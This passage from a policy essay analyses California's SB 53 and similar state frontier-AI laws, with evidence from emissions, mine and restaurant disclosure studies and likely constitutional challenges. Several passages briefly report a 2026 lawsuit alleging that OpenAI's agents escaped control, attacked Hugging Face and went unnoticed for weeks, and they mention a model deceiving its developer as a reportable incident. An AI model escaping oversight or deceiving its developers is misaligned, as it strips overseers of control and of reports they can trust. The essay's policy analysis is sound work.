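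Part of the case resembles the FTC's privacy cases. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", but for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state seeks an injunction and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

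Judging by the suit, a framework may matter most as evidence under older laws. A developer's detailed account of its precautions gives the state something specific to compare with what happened, and the older laws allow larger penalties than SB 53, as well as court orders. But the state must persuade a judge that assurances about safety were likely to mislead people or that unsafe testing was a nuisance, whereas under SB 53 it would only have to show that the company broke a rule in its framework.

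### What independent audits add

California said it did not know the full scope of OpenAI's incidents because the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An auditor with a legal right to see internal records could reduce that problem. Under the Illinois law, auditors will look for breaches every year from 2028, even if no employee has complained and no accident has happened.

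An auditor would also have to interpret the framework. An auditor checking OpenAI's compliance in the GPT-5.3-Codex case would have had to decide whether high cybersecurity risk was enough to require the extra safeguards, and then check which ones were running. A developer that expects this question has a reason to fix unclear wording in advance. But a yearly audit may take place months after a release, so it may find a breach too late to prevent it.

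The auditor's independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories reduced their pollution. The Illinois law bans payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The factories also had to meet a pollution limit set by the state, whereas an AI developer sets its own limits.

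The committee's analysis shows that SB 53 once included independent audits from 2030, until the legislature removed them to address opposition.

### Filing with the state in confidence

A developer may object less to disclosing a risk to an official than to publishing it. According to the committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, which they now summarise for the state in confidence.

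Courts have given states mixed guidance on whether confidentiality makes a duty to report easier to defend. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment firm challenged a rule that required large fund managers to send the SEC a quarterly list of their holdings. The D.C. Circuit held that the SEC could demand the list for its own use. The court considered the list one of many kinds of information the government needs to operate, and noted that First Amendment principles apply differently to securities regulation. It declined to decide whether publishing the list would violate the firm's rights, because the SEC had not yet ruled on the firm's request to keep it secret.

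The Supreme Court was much less willing to rely on confidentiality in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's demand for the names of charities' major donors, 6–3. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires such a demand to be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities a year but had hardly ever used them to start an investigation, and it could have subpoenaed them when it suspected fraud. It had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms online.

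The two cases concerned different interests. Donors may stop supporting an unpopular cause if they fear being identified, while a list of shares reveals nothing about anyone's beliefs. An incident report that records when Marlow lost control of a model and what the model did is more like the list of shares. A summary of Marlow's views on future risk is more open to legal challenge, especially in California, because in *NetChoice v. Bonta* the Ninth Circuit relied on the charity case to reject the argument that confidential reports compel no speech.

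The charity case also suggests that a state should be able to show that it uses the information it collects. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, may pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, and must produce a yearly summary without company names from 2027. It must also limit access to the internal-use reports to staff who need them, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do anything with those reports beyond protecting them. The state would therefore find it harder to explain why it needs them every three months.

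Keeping reports secret makes them less useful for safety, because customers, investors and outside researchers can't react to reports they never see. If the office has neither the expertise to understand an alarming report nor the power to act on it, filing the report may change little.

### When publication takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. It objected when Congress allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

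The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The government had made no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, Monsanto knew the agency might publish its data and chose to submit it in exchange for permission to sell. Even for data from the protected years, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not stop the agency from disclosing it.

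*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) was more favourable to companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if this could reduce risks to health. The First Circuit, sitting en banc, blocked the law. According to the lead opinion, a state could not demand valuable recipes merely in return for letting companies keep selling a lawful product, and Massachusetts had little evidence that publication would improve anyone's health. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2015, when it held that selling raisins was not a special government benefit comparable to Monsanto's pesticide permits.

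xAI relied on the Takings Clause as well as the First Amendment when it challenged AB 2013, the California law on training data, in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It claimed both that the law automatically took its property and that it interfered with reasonable expectations on which xAI had based its investments.

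The timing of AB 2013 helps xAI. As Sokhansanj explains, the law covers models released since January 2022, before it was passed, so a developer may have built a model without expecting to describe its data. *Reilly* also supports the argument that California can't require a company to give up a trade secret in exchange for access to its market. But xAI first has to show that a "high-level summary" would reveal a trade secret. The statute doesn't say how detailed the summary must be, and Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general ones. A statement that a model learned from public web pages and licensed news articles is far less useful to a rival than a detailed recipe for the training data.

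xAI's choice of remedy is another difficulty. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally shouldn't block a taking if the owner can obtain compensation afterwards, although the judges in *Reilly* did block one. Judge Bernal's refusal of a preliminary injunction in March 2026 left AB 2013 in force despite both of xAI's claims.

SB 53 is less vulnerable to such a claim because it allows redactions for trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls this a safety valve, though he notes that it may reduce transparency. Redaction can also weaken the adherence duty. If Marlow redacted the score at which its biology filter becomes mandatory, the rule would still bind Marlow, but a group like the Midas Project could no longer compare the published framework with the model's score and allege a breach. California would then depend on an employee's report or its own investigation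 to discover a breach.

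## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

California kept part of its climate disclosure law in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* partly because it had evidence that reporting changes conduct. WilmerHale reports that the Ninth Circuit credited studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. Morrison Foerster notes that the state had no relevant evidence for Scope 3, and the state lost that part of the case. A state that defends an AI law as a way to make developers safer will need similar evidence if a court applies intermediate or strict scrutiny.

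SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too little time for a careful study of its effects. A state would therefore have to base its argument on older disclosure laws, some of which worked much better than others.

### Greenhouse gas reports

Emissions can fall for many reasons, such as a recession or cheap natural gas. Researchers therefore compare companies that must report their emissions with similar companies that don't have to. If emissions fall by 10 per cent in the reporting group and 2 per cent in the other, they attribute the 8-percentage-point difference to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that emissions in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the law.

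Since 2013, British listed companies have had to state their total emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Companies with many sites, or with operations in several industries and countries, cut less.

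This effect is surprising because little of the information was new. The EU's carbon market already required each large plant to report verified emissions to a public register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies reported voluntarily to an investor-backed project. The law made each company add up its figures and print the total in a document that its directors approve and its shareholders receive.

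The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 working paper, Downar and colleagues had put the reduction at 14 to 18 per cent. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated about 16 per cent for the same law, but relied on voluntary reports and outside estimates of emissions. The 8 per cent figure is based on verified data, so it is safer to cite. But the same British law introduced other environmental reporting duties, and Downar and colleagues could not rule out that these contributed to the reduction.

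The effect of publication is clearer in an American programme. From 2010, over 6,200 industrial facilities had to measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which did not publish the figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that after publication, American facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent relative to Canadian ones. The reductions were concentrated in industries that cannot easily move production abroad, such as cement, and companies also invested more, so they do not seem to have simply cut production or moved it elsewhere.

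While only the agency saw the figures, Tomar found no significant reduction in emissions. That result is less certain, because hardly any facility had measured its emissions before 2010, so Tomar had to estimate the earlier levels. But it suggests that laws relying on confidential reports may not change what companies do.

Tomar left out power plants, where the results were less encouraging. Plants above the reporting threshold lowered their emission rates by about 7 per cent, but companies that also owned plants below the threshold appear to have shifted emissions to those plants, and the reduction disappeared at company level. AI developers could respond similarly. SB 53 requires Marlow to publish a transparency report when it releases a model but not when it uses one internally, so Marlow could avoid public disclosure by keeping a risky model inside the company.

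### Mines, chemicals and restaurants

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made mine owners that report to the SEC include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by these companies with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent. Federal inspectors write the citations, so companies could not have reduced them just by reporting less.

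Evidence on toxic chemicals is harder to interpret. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress required American factories to report their releases of listed chemicals. Reported releases fell by nearly half over about a decade, and Tomar notes that scholars credit the reports with a dramatic decline. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out.

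However, the reporting duty took effect nationwide at once, which left no obvious comparison group, and Congress tightened the rules on toxic air pollution in 1990. Factories also estimate their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) checked the reports against government air monitors. For lead and nitric acid, factories reported large reductions that the monitors did not show.

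Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their latest inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent. A letter grade in a window is about as easy to use as a disclosure can be, and the customers who read it are the people who might fall ill.

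Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades were introduced, so hospital admissions were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The same method also found an "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. An opponent could easily rebut a state that cited the 20 per cent figure in court today.

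Disclosure can also make conduct worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) found that providers responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. If Marlow must publish its test results, it has a similar temptation to choose tests that its model is likely to pass, or to put less effort into finding out what the model can do.

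### How a report reaches a manager's decision

Downar and colleagues explain their result by describing disclosure as a cycle. People read the information and treat the company differently, and managers anticipate this and change their conduct in advance. A company may therefore reduce its emissions because it fears losing customers over them, even if it never loses any.

The studies differ on whose reaction matters. In another version of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger attribute the British reductions to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. Share prices fell at companies with high emissions for their industry and rose at those with low emissions. Tomar, by contrast, found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. A government website listed the American data by facility, and an outsider needed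 many hours to add them up for each company.

Tomar found that facilities were comparing their emissions with each other's. Those that turned out to emit more than similar facilities made larger reductions, and the spread of emissions within industries shrank by 20 to 31 per cent. The reductions were also larger where a facility's senators favoured climate legislation, which suggests that managers were trying to prepare for new laws or avoid them.

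Disclosure may also have an effect inside the company, since managers tend to pay attention to what they have to measure. That probably depends on whether anyone's pay or promotion is tied to the result. The period when American facilities measured their emissions without publishing them gives little support to the idea that measurement alone is enough.

### Who would react to a report of catastrophic AI risk

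Suppose an AI developer reports that its new model gives useful help to people trying to make a biological weapon. A bank that uses the model to review contracts has little reason to cancel. The reviews are as accurate as before, and the bank is no more exposed to an epidemic than a bank that uses a rival's model. It might cancel if the model had leaked the bank's files, because the bank itself would bear the loss. Buyers therefore put more pressure on a developer over reliability and data security than over harm to strangers.

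Investors are in a similar position, because they can lose no more than they invested. They still have reason to worry about lawsuits and new regulation, which a report of serious danger makes more likely. But much of this pressure depends on investors expecting courts and legislatures to act.

Greenhouse gases also mostly harm people who never deal with the company, yet emissions fell after disclosure. This makes the emissions studies a better guide to AI than the mine or restaurant studies. The two forces Tomar identified could both affect AI developers. Their managers know that three states have passed laws and that Congress is considering one. Engineers at Marlow can read a rival's published report and learn that a competing product already uses a safeguard Marlow thought impractical. Researchers who care about safety can also compare employers, and Marlow needs to hire them.

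Comparison with rivals could also lower standards, because managers who learn that every competitor tests less than they do may decide to release sooner. Tomar saw facilities become more like their cleaner peers, but a facility that saves fuel also saves money. Marlow may lose its lead if it spends an extra month testing. The American emissions reports also used common units and covered individual boilers and furnaces. AI frameworks follow no common format, which makes it harder to see which developers are behind.

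Marlow's summaries of risk from internal use are confidential, like the disclosures in the period when Tomar found no effect. Any change in companies' conduct would therefore depend on what officials do with the summaries.

#### Why the effect will be hard to prove

Researchers can count emissions because they happen every day, but catastrophes are so rare that it is hard to tell whether disclosure makes them less likely. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a disclosure law reduces this by 8 per cent, to 0.92 per cent. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes falls from 0.5 to 0.46. No study could detect that reduction, even though it could be worth a great deal.

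To show that a disclosure law changes what developers do, a state would have to measure things such as how many dangerous-capability tests they run, how often they delay a release because of a result, or how often outside testers defeat the safeguards. It would also need figures from before the law took effect and from developers the law does not cover. A good comparison group may not exist, because there are only a handful of large developers and most of them operate worldwide. Legislators who expect a constitutional challenge would do well to start collecting figures before a new duty begins.

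### What AI developers have done so far

The longest record of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. It scores companies on 100 indicators of whether they publish information about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Much of that gain came because the researchers asked companies for information, and the average company disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators.

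*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had dropped to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, so part of the drop reflects a harder test. Still, the results suggest that public scoring has limited influence on large developers. The researchers thought the leading companies wanted to avoid an embarrassing score but had little reason to seek a high one.

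Companies have also been uneven in showing that they keep voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments that the Biden administration negotiated from 2023. The average score was 53 per cent overall but 17 per cent on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only public conduct, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights without saying so. A disclosure duty would at least help outsiders tell whether it had.

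Reviews of safety frameworks suggest that AI developers could also learn a lot from each other, if they compare themselves as the American factories did. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Few companies said how much risk they would tolerate or what would make them pause development. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 52 per cent.

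These scores all predate SB 53's duties, so they show what developers published voluntarily, not what the law has changed. For the period since, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 is consistent with the group's account. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's published framework with the model's release and allege a breach within days. This counts somewhat in the law's favor, as evidence that publication helps outsiders check a company, but it doesn't yet show that publication makes the company more careful.

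#### Reporting the incidents of 2026

The nearest precedent for incident reporting is the state laws that require companies to tell people when someone steals their data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky et al., 2011) used the different dates on which states adopted these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. People who receive a breach notice can protect themselves, for example by cancelling a bank card, but a confidential report to a state office doesn't give potential victims of an AI incident that chance.

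SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a legal deadline speeds up reporting. California alleges that the company missed signs of its agents' escape for weeks, which is a different problem that a deadline does not solve.

California's 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident. If Marlow's monitoring is poor and the company takes six weeks to notice a reportable incident, it can report two weeks later and still be on time. A company with better monitoring has to report sooner and will probably report more often, so a count of reported incidents can make the more careful developer look worse.

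### Is disclosure too weak?

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against mandatory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). In their view, legislators like disclosure because it looks like action and costs the public budget almost nothing. But it works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and people read it, understand it and act on it. People who already receive dozens of notices have good reason to ignore another.

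There is solid evidence that people ignore disclosures. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Marlow's customers are unlikely to study its safety framework more closely.

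This criticism mainly concerns disclosures meant to help ordinary people make unfamiliar decisions. A framework can have an effect with far fewer readers. Most people never saw the emissions data that American factories reported, but the factories still cut their emissions, apparently because competitors and legislators could see the data. For frontier AI, a few journalists, rival engineers and government lawyers may be enough. But officials can be overloaded too. If an office with a small technical staff receives long summaries from every large developer each quarter, the staff may barely read them.

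Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they do but never to prove that it works. The Act does not define an adequate risk assessment or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails one. The article scores the Act at 1.75 out of 5 on four principles of AI oversight and says that such a law "would not have prevented Chernobyl". It also points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

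These examples prove less than the article suggests. They show that disclosure was not enough, which few of its defenders would deny, but a law can reduce harm without ending it. The article also omits SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework, the part of the Act that most directly governs conduct. The article's point about missing standards is stronger. Companies that cut their factories' emissions knew that a lower number was better. A framework contains no such number, so Marlow could publish a longer one each year without making its models any safer.

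Defenders of disclosure can reply that it gives legislatures the knowledge they need to write sensible standards. Congress funded the American emissions programme when a price on carbon seemed likely, and the agency's main goal was to collect data for future rules. Disclosure may also have informed the 1990 rewrite of the law on toxic air pollution, since legislators had the first reports on toxic chemicals by then. Reports on frontier models could likewise show which tests predict real failures and which safeguards developers can afford.

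Later events give this reply mixed support. The prospects for a national carbon price faded around the time the programme began, but the Environmental Protection Agency later used the data to write narrower rules, such as its 2016 methane standards for the oil and gas industry. A record can help officials write a later rule, but it does not produce one by itself. A legislature that has passed a disclosure act may also feel that it has dealt with the problem. The reply is more convincing if the statute assigns someone to use the record. SB 53 does this to a limited extent, through yearly public summaries of incidents and yearly recommendations on updating its definitions.

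The value of the record also depends on which events get reported. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers about mistakes and near misses. It removes the names, and aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. Most of these reports concern flights that landed safely, so they can reveal a hazard before it causes a crash. The three state AI laws leave out most such events. Companies must report thefts of model weights and losses of control only after someone has been hurt, so legislators who rely on the reports will learn little from failures that hurt no one.

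## Which frontier safety duties would survive a court challenge

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and nobody appears to have challenged it in court. The same seems true of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, whose main duties begin in 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold still described a suit over such laws as a possibility. Any forecast therefore has to rely on cases about other statutes.

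Developers have practical reasons not to sue. The largest have already published frameworks and system cards, the penalties are small compared with their revenue, and a company that sued to keep its safety tests private would invite questions about the results. A developer can also wait until a state sues it and then raise the First Amendment as a defence. xAI is the most likely challenger, since it sued over three other state AI laws, in California, Colorado and Minnesota, within about seven months.

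The Minnesota case suggests that a late challenger may struggle to win an injunction. xAI challenged the state's ban on "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate body parts to pictures of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company sued nearly three months after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect. In September 2026 the judge refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violated the First Amendment, and xAI has appealed. Other courts are more willing to treat any loss of free speech as irreparable harm. Still, a developer that sought an injunction against SB 53 now would be acting more than 14 months after Newsom signed it.

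### The federal task force and Colorado's AI Act

The federal government can also sue. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a group to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. She did so in a Department of Justice memo of 9 January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* lists three grounds for suing: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations displace it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful". A compelled-speech claim would fall under the last. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous state laws and restrict broadband funding for states that kept them, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

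The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes. The Act would have required developers of AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". They would also have had to disclose how they evaluated and reduced it.

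xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its claims that the Act violated the First Amendment, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity. The speech claim had two parts. xAI argued that the duty of care would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says, and that the disclosure duty would separately force the company to speak.

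Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that the department's complaint alleged that the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorising discrimination by race and sex.

No judge ruled on these claims. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, which a magistrate judge approved on 27 April. xAI would postpone its request for an injunction until the state had finished writing rules, and the attorney general would not enforce the Act until 14 days after a ruling on that request. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement law, which takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments,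 and instead requires companies to tell people when AI was involved in a decision that went against them. xAI's suit was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) attributes the repeal to the two legal challenges and the replacement bill. The challenges surely added pressure, but the bill reflected the recommendations of a working group the governor had convened the previous autumn, according to Mondaq. The case sets no precedent for the frontier laws, and the equal protection claim has no obvious use against a law about biological weapons. But it shows that a lawsuit can help change a statute without a ruling. In Colorado, the legislature replaced conduct duties with disclosure.

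Colorado appears to be the only state whose AI law the Justice Department has challenged in court. In October 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche folded the task force into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says will coordinate the department's civil suits over AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the department plans to strengthen routine reporting on AI risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards. The department could still sue California, but it would be challenging duties similar to the measures it plans to promote.

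### The case against published risk assessments

SB 53's duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments is more exposed than most. Relying on *Sanchez*, the climate disclosure case, a challenger could argue:

1. A risk assessment is a predictive judgment. Marlow has to say what strangers might do with its model and how much harm could follow.
2. Predictive judgments on a politically contested subject are not commercial speech.
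3. A law that compels noncommercial speech must pass strict scrutiny.
4. The state has less restrictive means. It could encourage voluntary reports, test models itself or regulate dangerous releases directly.

#### Does the duty demand a prediction?

SB 53 requires Marlow to summarise assessments it carries out under its own framework, along with their results. Marlow can do that by reporting a test score and whether the score crossed the framework's threshold, which are facts about the past.

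The challenger would reply that before writing the threshold, someone at Marlow had to predict that a model above it could be dangerous. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk, so a developer cannot write a threshold without making some prediction about future harm.

California can argue that Marlow chose its own method and wording, whereas SB 261 required companies to answer questions from an outside framework about hypothetical climates. This argument has limited force, because California lost *X Corp.* even though the social media companies in that case could also use their own definitions.

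#### Is the assessment commercial speech?

The state can link a risk assessment to a commercial transaction more easily than it could link climate-risk reports to one. The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because it concerned other companies' conduct, but a risk assessment concerns Marlow's own product and accompanies its release. In *X Corp.* the court also saw no economic reason for companies to write the required reports, but AI developers were publishing system cards at launch before any state required them to.

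xAI has supplied California with another argument. National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) quotes its complaint against the training-data law, which said that consumers are "far more interested in evaluating how an end-product performs" than in technical details about datasets. Safety test results are evidence of how a product performs.

But catastrophic harm would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from Marlow, so a court could decide that the report serves citizens rather than buyers. The state should therefore show that business customers use such results, for example when they choose a supplier or buy insurance.

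AI safety is also becoming more political. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that Democrats, who won back control of Congress in November 2026, stress the need to regulate AI, while Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves. In *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit gave weight to the political dispute around each subject, so a challenger's case gets somewhat stronger as AI safety becomes an election issue, even though the legal tests have not changed. California can still answer that nobody disputes the danger of biological weapons, but that answer is weaker for a loss of human control over a model, because experts disagree about how likely a disaster is.

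#### Would strict scrutiny be fatal?

The third premise correctly describes Ninth Circuit law, but a state can sometimes pass strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, without requiring proof that each piece of advice would lead to violence.

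The government won that case partly because judges defer to Congress and the president on national security, and a state legislature cannot count on the same deference. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the state's studies did not show that the games caused children to act violently. A state with no direct evidence that published assessments prevent catastrophes would face a similar problem.

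#### Are there less restrictive means?

An alternative defeats a law under strict scrutiny only if it would serve the state's purpose about as well. The Ninth Circuit thought voluntary reports might do so for climate risk. For AI, the state can point to a poor record of voluntary disclosure, including the falling transparency scores and missing information about how developers protect model weights. That evidence predates SB 53 and covers more than catastrophic risk, but it is directly relevant to whether voluntary disclosure is enough.

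California also cannot easily produce the information itself. Officials can test Marlow's models only after release, and they cannot switch off the safeguards to find out what the models can do without them.

Direct regulation is harder to dismiss as a less restrictive alternative, since a ban on dangerous releases compels no speech. But officials could not enforce a ban on releasing models above a certain score unless someone told them the score. The ban would therefore need its own reporting duty, though probably a narrower and confidential one.

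The outcome will probably depend on the first two premises. If judges think the Act requires test results, California has a little better than an even chance of keeping the duty. If they think it requires Marlow's opinion about how dangerous the future will be, the state will probably lose. The attorney general could improve the odds by telling the court that California accepts measured results as a complete summary.

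New York and Illinois would defend their laws in other circuits, which do not have to follow *Sanchez*. In 2001, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld a Vermont law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury. It applied *Zauderer* even though the law aimed to protect the environment, not to correct a deception. In 2006, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down a state law that required an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games. It considered the sticker an opinion about the game, not a fact. Illinois, like California, would therefore need to distinguish results from judgments.

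### The other duties

The duty to publish a framework resembles the reports in *X Corp.* because the state chooses the topics. But the Ninth Circuit left open whether California could demand the text of a company's terms of service, and a framework, like terms of service, is a set of working rules. New York's wording may be easier to defend than California's in one respect, because Marlow would describe its practice when explaining how it "handles" a risk but would have more room for opinion when explaining how it "approaches" one. But New York's demand for detail increases the burden. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. The duty is weakest on this point because the state defined the category of "catastrophic risk".

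The duty to follow the framework does not compel speech. The closest precedent may be *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name. The newspapers had set the limits on their own speech, just as Marlow writes the rules that bind it. Marlow could object that the newspapers made their promise freely, while SB 53 requires it to make one. But a state can require a company to have safety procedures and use them, whether or not the company publishes anything.

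Release dates, supported languages and intended uses are plain facts about a product. The main uncertainty about whether a duty to disclose them would survive comes from the training-data case. Judge Bernal refused xAI an injunction but, as Sokhansanj and Arnold report, warned that the company might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits." He thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more information than necessary. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defended the law on appeal by citing its interest in transparency. Disclosing a release date is much less burdensome than summarizing datasets, so that duty might survive even if California loses the appeal.

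The duty to submit internal-use summaries is the most vulnerable to a court challenge. Like the children's design law, it requires companies to report on risk, and the state can't easily call the summaries commercial speech because Marlow isn't selling the model at that stage. The court in *NetChoice* blocked the assessment requirement even though the assessments were confidential. California can best argue that it requires only a summary of existing assessments, and that a company could limit the summary to its test results. The state could make the duty easier to defend by asking for copies of the results instead, since producing an existing record requires less new speech than writing a report about risk.

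Duties to report incidents are much more likely to survive a challenge. American employers must report a work-related death to federal officials within eight hours, and nobody regards that as a political statement. A developer also can't refuse to report by invoking the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, because it does not protect companies. The duty to explain why an event qualifies is the most vulnerable part, particularly when the event is a model's deception of its own developer. Marlow might agree that its model gave a false answer but dispute that the model "deceived" anyone.

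The first part of the Illinois audit requirement regulates conduct, because the developer has to hire an auditor and open its records. Listed companies have had to hire auditors for their accounts since the 1930s. It is less clear whether Illinois can make Marlow publish an auditor's opinion that Marlow considers wrong. The state could avoid most of that problem by having the auditor file the summary with the state, which would then publish it on its own website. The Supreme Court suggested this kind of alternative in *Riley*.

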